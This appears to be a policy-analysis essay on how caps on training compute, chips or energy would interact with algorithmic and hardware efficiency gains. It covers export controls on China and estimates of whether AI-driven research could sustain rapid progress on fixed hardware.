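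A second improvement is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase on the model, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following OpenAI's rule wasted little compute at the scale where OpenAI had tested it, but more in larger runs.

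At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers raises efficiency 352-fold and the rebalancing raises it 3.7-fold. All other changes together raise it 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured by logarithms, which the paper uses because gains multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold.

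A developer whose training runs stop growing keeps the efficiency advantage that transformers already provide, but that advantage stops increasing. The paper illustrates this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. A rate calculated against a 2012 baseline is therefore a poor guide to how much efficiency a developer with capped compute will gain next year.

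### Five orders of magnitude

The largest LSTM runs in these experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by roughly five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain at either extreme, so the claim about where the gains came from is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

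Tuning is a harder problem, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Two papers on optimizers show how much this can matter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the advantage of newer optimizers over the standard one shrinks as models grow, to only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) then found that adjusting the settings properly for each size kept the advantage at about 1.4-fold up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests the decline was largely due to tuning rather than scale. If the larger LSTMs were badly tuned, that could also explain some of the transformer's growing advantage.

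The paper may also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks and each token is sent to only a few of them, so the model can hold many more parameters without using more FLOP per token. The paper treats the gain from this design as twofold at every scale, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a gain that grows with compute and predicts more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. Data from released models can't yet show which is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that compute needs may fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but it had too few models to check.

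### Methods that work at any scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided improvements into *compute-dependent* ones, which help mainly in large runs, and *compute-independent* ones, which help at every size. From published results, they estimated compute-dependent gains of 20- to 50-fold from the transformer and 7- to 11-fold from mixture of experts. They estimated compute-independent gains of about 1.7-fold each from layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order).

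They then trained small GPT-2-style models with and without several of these methods. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Classified as | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.5 | 1.8 |

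The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as the classification predicts, but the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiments used only two sizes and short training runs, so they cannot show whether that gain would settle near 1.8 or disappear. The categories also rest partly on judgement. Multi-query attention, for example, mostly makes a finished model faster to run, which is little evidence about training at any scale.

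Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, because compute-independent methods would remain available. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the group, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain so far. If so, developers under a cap would still make real improvements, but only a small fraction of those expected from past progress.

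### Stronger caps, weaker research bans

In August 2026, the research group Forethought worked out what this implies for policy in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The notes use the first version of the Gundlach paper, which covered a longer period and reported larger total gains than the current one. By those figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only 155-fold for a hypothetical developer held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and about every 13 months, or roughly 1.9-fold a year, in the second.

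Even the 155-fold gain comes mostly from the one-time switch to transformers. Forethought puts the gain from that switch at 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷, which suggests about 60-fold at 10¹⁸. The other changes in the calculation would then have contributed only 2.6-fold in about eight years, or 13 percent a year, though that figure largely leaves out better training data.

The first of Forethought's two conclusions is that a limit on training runs should hold for longer than its supporters feared, which weakens the case for also banning research. If efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, instead of the threefold that Scher and colleagues assumed, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about seven years instead of four to come within reach of the training runs their treaty allows.

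The second is that efforts to hold back research will work less well if compute keeps growing. In *AI 2040*, training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while governments slow the discovery of better methods. But methods whose advantage grows with scale are easier to notice in larger runs. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at today's scale, so somebody would soon find it. More compute would also make it possible to use methods that don't work at all in smaller runs.

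This result is awkward for Plan A because its growing stock of legal chips would make its research restrictions harder to enforce. A plan that limits compute somewhat slows progress in methods without having to restrict research directly.

Forethought cautions that if each scale of training has its own set of useful methods, past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how much remains to be found at 10²⁶. Researchers have had decades to explore small networks but only a year or two at the largest scale. A cap set near today's frontier could therefore leave them many unexplored methods that work within the limit.

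### Gains from data and reinforcement learning

Recent evidence weighs against the idea that progress depends on ever larger training runs. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, observed that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. He also cites a comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The difference implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell two- to fivefold a year, though distillation may account for some of the drop.

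Patel and Han (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With compute held at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest design a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlap, so the joint improvement is smaller than the 44-fold that multiplying them would suggest. Patel and Han put it at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

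Most of those data sets are different selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so much. Filtering also seems to help less as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, given enough compute, models trained on the unfiltered text beat models trained on any of the filtered versions tested. An uncapped developer with huge training runs would therefore benefit less from filtering. A capped developer would stay closer to the amounts of compute at which careful filtering helps, so a cap may slow this kind of progress less than most other kinds.

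The table compares the three estimates at fixed training compute.

| Comparison | Training compute held at | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 20-fold fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, from the first version of the Gundlach paper | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 4.7 years | 7.2 years |
| Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 2- to 5-fold | 1.9 to 4.3 years | 2.9 to 6.6 years |

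Efficiency gains measured at small scale are clearly slower than threefold a year, but the one estimate from a large training run may not be below that rate. All three estimates apply better to a limit on the size of a training run than to a cap on a developer's total compute, because the researchers who found the methods behind these gains had more compute for experiments every year.

None of the small-scale studies tests reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of its practice problems, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it began to work for language models once pretraining had made them good enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably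 depends on scale for similar reasons, but knows of no study that measures how it changes with compute.

If reinforcement learning does need a minimum scale, a low compute cap would limit the gains from it much more effectively than a high one. A developer held to GPT-2's compute would have gained little from it. A developer held to 10²⁵ FLOP could use it successfully, with compute to spare, since DeepSeek-R1, one of the first successful reasoning models, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Even the treaty's limit is only a factor of four below R1's compute, and better pretraining could close that gap within a few years.

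### Export controls as a partial test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest thing to an input cap on developers near the frontier, but they apply only to some developers, and the others have kept buying chips.

The best-known evidence that efficiency can make up for missing chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Sanderson and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on H100s and performed no better. Meta's model came out five months earlier and used 11 times as many chip-hours.

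Much of that difference probably has little to do with scarcity. At a rate of threefold a year, five months of ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 1.6. DeepSeek used mixture of experts and Meta did not, which could explain most of the rest. The count also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and some people doubt the company's figures altogether. Mixture of experts is one of the methods that seem to work best in large runs, so DeepSeek's success does not show that a developer with very little compute could have done the same.

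DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on chip shipments were the company's problem and that money never had been. The bans therefore limited the chips DeepSeek could get, but it still built a model close to the frontier.

How strict the cap really was is less clear. The controls apply to new sales, so Chinese companies could keep using chips they already owned, including H800s that they had bought legally before the United States banned those as well in October 2023. They could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that sales to the foreign units of Chinese companies need a licence too, a requirement that Quartz (2026) reports had existed since 2023. The government had meanwhile loosened the cap elsewhere. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that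 it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the agency that runs the controls.)

Chinese labs could also learn from American companies whose compute wasn't capped, by reading about their methods and distilling their models. Chinese progress since 2022 is therefore good evidence about the effects of capping some developers' compute, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a global cap.

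### Closing the gaps

In November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

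The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, that many chips could repeat the final training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company could in principle rent that much computing power in each of several separate places. The limit therefore constrains the next generation of models much more than copies of the last one.

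American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that these safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that Z.ai had planned to release in November. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release still brought the same advance, Moonshot would progress at most half as fast.

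Z.ai has responded partly by trying to make its models more efficient. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three to four times that size. Parameter count is only a rough guide to training compute, and a company in Z.ai's position has a strong incentive to present its work this way. Still, a focus on efficiency is what one would expect from a developer with capped compute.

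The estimated current gap between Chinese and American models is fairly small. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months as the new restrictions take hold. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a lag of six to nine months amounts to a three- to sixfold disadvantage in effective compute. The disadvantage would presumably be larger without distillation and rented chips.

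If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing stronger models to copy, because both restrictions tightened at nearly the same time. This matters less for forecasting the effects of a global cap, since developers under a cap would eventually have to do without both.

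## Can AI researchers raise efficiency without more compute?

People did most of the research behind the gains measured so far. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers are software that runs on the capped chips, so better algorithms let a lab run more of them. If a lab learns to run its models with half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next improvement. Whether this lets a capped developer keep up its old pace depends on how quickly good ideas run out and on how much AI researchers need experiments.

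### The loop on fixed hardware

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research and the lab never gets another chip. Let A be the efficiency of its software and S the total research effort it has spent so far. The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times A doubles when S doubles once:

**A ∝ S^r**

To double A, the lab has to multiply S by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the same chips supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

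**2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 8 months, which is close to a threefold gain per year. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the next three take 10.8, 14.5 and 19.5 months. If r is 1.2, the factor is about 0.89 and they take 7.1, 6.3 and 5.7 months.

| Fall in compute needed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
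|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 years | 2.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 100-fold | 12 years | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 500-fold | 26 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |

If the compute needed to train a given model fell 500-fold, 16 H100s could, within a year, train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about six years. Something would stop efficiency from growing this way before then, but perhaps not before the cap had failed.

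The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers work twice as fast, although copies running side by side will duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling their number raises the speed by only 41 percent, the factor at r = 0.7 drops from 1.35 to 1.16 and the factor at r = 1.2 rises from 0.89 to 0.94. Both the slowdown and the acceleration become gentler, but the dividing line between them is still r = 1.

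It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Until AI can, the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. In Tadepalli's model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a cap would stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues account for that shortage, as well as shortages of human labour and of compute to run AI researchers.

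### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The forecast of slower compute growth used 0.95 for essentially the same ratio, with experiments as the measure of effort. At that value, each doubling takes about 4 percent longer than the last and a 500-fold fall takes 6.9 years, so progress would hardly seem to slow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write that a 2024 study by Erdil and others found values above 1 possible, based on imperfect evidence that varied between fields of software.

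Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 percent chance that AI-run software research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Those odds fit better with an r above 1, but the switch from human to AI researchers could suddenly increase research effort and produce one very fast year even if r were lower. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, by contrast, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

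The uncertainty easily covers both 0.7 and 1.2, and that difference determines whether a cap lasts a generation or four years. But the table counts only the effort of AI researchers. If they also need to run experiments, and the cap fixes the number of chips available for experiments, the pace shown in all three columns may be too fast.

### When experiments run short

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If research labour L and experiment compute E carry equal weight, research output is

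**output = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of E × L. The table holds E at 1 and raises L.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 4-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.83 | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30-fold | No ceiling |

When σ is below 1, research has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that on fixed hardware, software progress can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. But in that case a fixed human staff could set off the same explosion, which they find fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r must exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, so if labour and compute have equal weights, r would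 have to exceed 2. That threshold applies to the returns on labour and compute together, but not all published estimates of r measure effort that way.

AI researchers could weaken a cap on compute even if there is a ceiling on how much they can speed up progress. If experiments are frozen and extra labour contributes nothing, a 500-fold gain in efficiency might take 44 years, according to the middle column of the earlier table on frozen experiments. With σ at 0.7, abundant AI labour could raise the pace up to fivefold, and at that pace the same gain would take about nine years. Progress would not keep accelerating, but most of the delay the cap was meant to provide would be lost.

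### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers replace each other easily, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee as the price fell. The slope of that response gives σ.

In Whitfill and Wu's simplest version, σ was 2.58. If labour and compute have equal weights, 100 times the labour would then raise research output about 35-fold on the same chips. They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which have become more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. When they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the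 model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, 100 times the labour adds nothing.

Neither number deserves much weight. The data set has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The employee counts include sales and operations staff, and the authors estimated many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. They had no data on research compute over time, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That is a serious problem for the version that depends on the number of experiments.

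The disagreement does help in comparing caps. A limit on the size of training runs stops near-frontier experiments from growing, but the lab keeps buying chips and can run more of these experiments each year. This eases the bottleneck in the pessimistic version. A cap on the total stock of chips prevents that.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) had answered the argument for a bottleneck a few months earlier. It responded to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress between 2-fold and 100-fold. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful. Researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments,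 stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every piece of code, most of which have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

He also points out that the economic studies measure what happens when firms hire more workers, and that the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold in these studies. The loop would multiply labour by thousands and also make the workers smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

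Davidson also argues that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, so a lab with fixed chips can run more of them over time. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could support fell over the previous decade, as training runs outgrew the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is decent evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about the effect of capping total compute, since both the number of researchers and their total compute grew enormously over that decade.

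Forethought concludes that σ for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value matters little at first, since a hundred times the labour yields a 6-fold gain at the low end of that range and a 10-fold gain at the high end. With 100,000 times the labour, the gain is 20-fold at the low end and over 300-fold at the high end. Davidson therefore expects compute to slow the later stages of an acceleration more than the early ones. He put the chance that software alone would raise effective compute by a factor of 100,000 in under a year at 10 to 40 percent, though a small fraction of that increase could be enough to make a cap fail.

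### Inventions that needed few chips

In July 2025, Barnett studied how much compute had been needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the original paper, added up the operations used in its experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or one equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Today a machine with eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about three and a half hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check the results without training a model. However, some of these nine need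 a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures for total operations are lower bounds, since papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often tested whether an idea worked at scale. Leaving out those later tests matters a great deal for the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Its inventors could build it with eight old chips, but they could not have used those chips to learn how large its advantage would be in 2023. He also leaves out innovations that companies kept secret and everything done after pretraining.

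There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers who had plenty of compute had little reason to economise. Many could have stopped unpromising experiments sooner or run fewer chips for longer.

The trend is less favourable to researchers under a compute cap than the total is. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues to 2028, the median such innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. One of the treaty's unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s would need five years to perform that many operations. Some of the growth must come from researchers using more compute because they had more, as it got cheaper and companies bought more of it. If the rest reflects real need, a cap that would have allowed half of past innovations will allow less than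 half of new ones.

### AI systems that save compute

The inventors in Barnett's account were people, but AI systems have since begun to make such improvements too. The early gains were small. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent in 2025. If efficiency triples each year, the field as a whole makes that much progress in a little over three days.

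Later systems do much better on small problems, such as the test program that Anthropic's Claude made about 52 times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

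Both tests reward getting more from the same hardware, which is what a developer with capped compute needs. But the pilot measured how much human time a better model saves, and it provides little evidence of how much compute a lab would eventually save. There is also a limit to how much engineers can speed up code without a better algorithm, which they reach once they have removed the wasted operations and kept the chips busy.

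Labs need experiments to find better algorithms, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose them. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. The models were compared with 24 human experts who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding assistant, and the best attempt became the baseline.

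Claude Opus 5.5 reached a given score 2.3 times as fast as this baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its better choices had the same effect as 2.3 times as much computing time. The equivalent figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of growth in hardware efficiency and investment are consistent with a lab's experiment compute growing 3.75-fold a year. If that compute stopped growing entirely, the lab could make up for the lost growth if its AI's skill at choosing experiments doubled every six months. The recent trend is twice as fast as that, and the older one was less than half as fast.

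The same benchmark also produced less alarming results. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, ignoring the compute used, the models' results relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but their results after the full 40 hours have improved at the old rate. A developer under a permanent compute cap probably cares more about how good the final result is than how soon it arrives.

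The models also relied on known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained nothing new either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour tasks as to the AI. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was due to chance, while the strongest experts measured the random variation first. Real research problems usually have no visible scoring rule, and when the researchers hid the rule on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

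The 40-hour budget also leaves out the computing that the AI researcher uses. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100. At the prices AI companies charge, running the models therefore cost more than the experiments. A cap on total chips would limit both. More thinking seems to save experiments. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient for 53 percent more money, though the interval includes no gain. At those figures, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would gain nothing from the extra thinking.

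Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the loop sustains itself if research effort grows by at least 0.154 (in natural logarithms) for each point that AI gains on Epoch AI's capability index. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated about 0.09, a little under 60 percent of that threshold, without counting better choices of experiments. Those choices would raise the effective amount of experiment compute by 0.151 per point. When they are counted, the loop sustains itself across most of the plausible range if AI runs the whole lab. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the spending.

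That calculation is the most direct argument so far that a cap on the stock of chips could fail even if no one exceeds it. It assumes that skill at short tasks on one chip, with quick and reliable scores, will carry over at the same rate to experiments on thousands of chips. It also assumes that the three-month doubling will continue, although that trend is based on less than a year of models and there is a limit to how much the choice of experiments can improve.

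### A faster lab with more chips

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect of AI researchers on a whole company. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the evaluators think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They attribute about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, which mostly helps human researchers because it can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

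The assessment ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. This seems to suggest that a shortage of compute for experiments is not holding AI researchers back.

The amount of labour behind the speed-up suggests otherwise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if overall progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old pace, methods must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If labour and compute have equal weight, a 12-fold rise in labour that yields a 2.5- to 3-fold rise in output implies an elasticity of substitution between them of about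 0.7 to 0.8.

Two earlier guesses differ on how much labour it takes to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough, and takes Anthropic's own estimate to be about 40 times. The same conversion gives an elasticity of 1.5 or more for the first guess and 0.6 to 0.7 for the second. These figures are rough, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra attributes part of the gap between labour and output to ideas getting harder to find, which would mean a higher elasticity than the 12-fold figure implies.

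Anthropic's researchers probably had more chips for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. Allowing for the extra compute lowers AI's share of the speed-up from 80 percent to less than half. If so, the same AI help without the extra compute would have raised the pace to less than 1.5 times the old one, instead of doubling it. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives rather than from measurements. He sees this argument as a reason for governments to limit research compute.

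Tadepalli borrows a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the same model gives a rough idea of what a capped lab would need. It makes software progress proportional to

**labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Suppose a lab's staff grew 1.6-fold a year before the cap, as OpenAI's has, and its research compute grew 3.75-fold. If the compute then stops growing, labour has to grow about 4.7-fold a year to keep research effort rising at its old rate. A threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, the best current estimate, would supply most of that growth without any new chips. To supply the rest, AI researchers would have to become about 1.6 times as productive each year, which seems well within reach on recent trends.

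However, the equation has an elasticity of 1. If the true figure is 0.7, as the low end of the reports from Anthropic's staff would suggest, the required growth in labour gets steeper every year, and within a few years no amount of labour is enough. Anthropic's own forecast has a similar condition. The company predicts that AI will be able to design its successor without human help if the trend goes far enough, "and given enough compute".

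## How far can better hardware stretch a cap on energy or chips?

A limit on electricity or the number of chips, unlike a limit on FLOP, allows more computation whenever an owner replaces old chips with better ones.

### Gains per watt, per chip and per dollar

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that rate, of about 40 percent, from only nine leading AI chips. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast of AI's power needs from a research institute for the electricity industry, also cites a rate of 26 percent, from a broader set of 47 chips. Recent chips don't settle which rate is right. Nvidia's B200 does 62 percent more operations per joule than the H100 did two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year, while a Google chip improved by 67 percent in little more than a year.

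Speed per chip has grown faster than energy efficiency, at about 60 percent a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. This is partly because newer chips draw more power (700 watts for the H100, 1,000 for the B200). Better hardware therefore adds computing power faster under a cap on the number of chips than under a cap on electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that chip speed per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Prices affect how soon an owner under a cap can afford to replace old chips, though neither an energy cap nor a chip cap depends on price.

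### Better circuits and shorter numbers

Some of these gains come from better circuits and some from less precise arithmetic, which uses fewer bits to store each number. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed per chip grew 36 percent a year at a fixed precision of 16 bits. If that figure is comparable with the 60 percent above, about two-thirds of the growth (in logarithms) came from more transistors, better manufacturing and more specialised designs. The rest came from lower-precision numbers and from circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses.

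EPRI treats the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers as a one-time doubling of energy efficiency. Spread over five years, the doubling raises efficiency growth from 33 to 52 percent a year for that period only. The real gain may be smaller, since training with less precise numbers can produce a worse model or leave more of the chip idle.

### 100 megawatts for 100 days

Suppose a law limits a data centre to 100 megawatts, and its owner fills it with H100s. An H100 in a standard server accounts for about 1,275 watts, and cooling brings that to roughly 1,400. At 40 percent utilisation, each joule buys about 2.8 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP. A run of 100 days then comes to

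**10⁸ watts × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

A supply of 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 H100s. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of its current Rubin chips into the same amount of power. The table shows how many FLOP each set of chips would perform in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. It also projects the Rubin figures five years ahead at each of the two measured rates of improvement.

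| Chips in the 100-megawatt site | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (late 2022) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | Not supported |
| Rubin (2026) | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |
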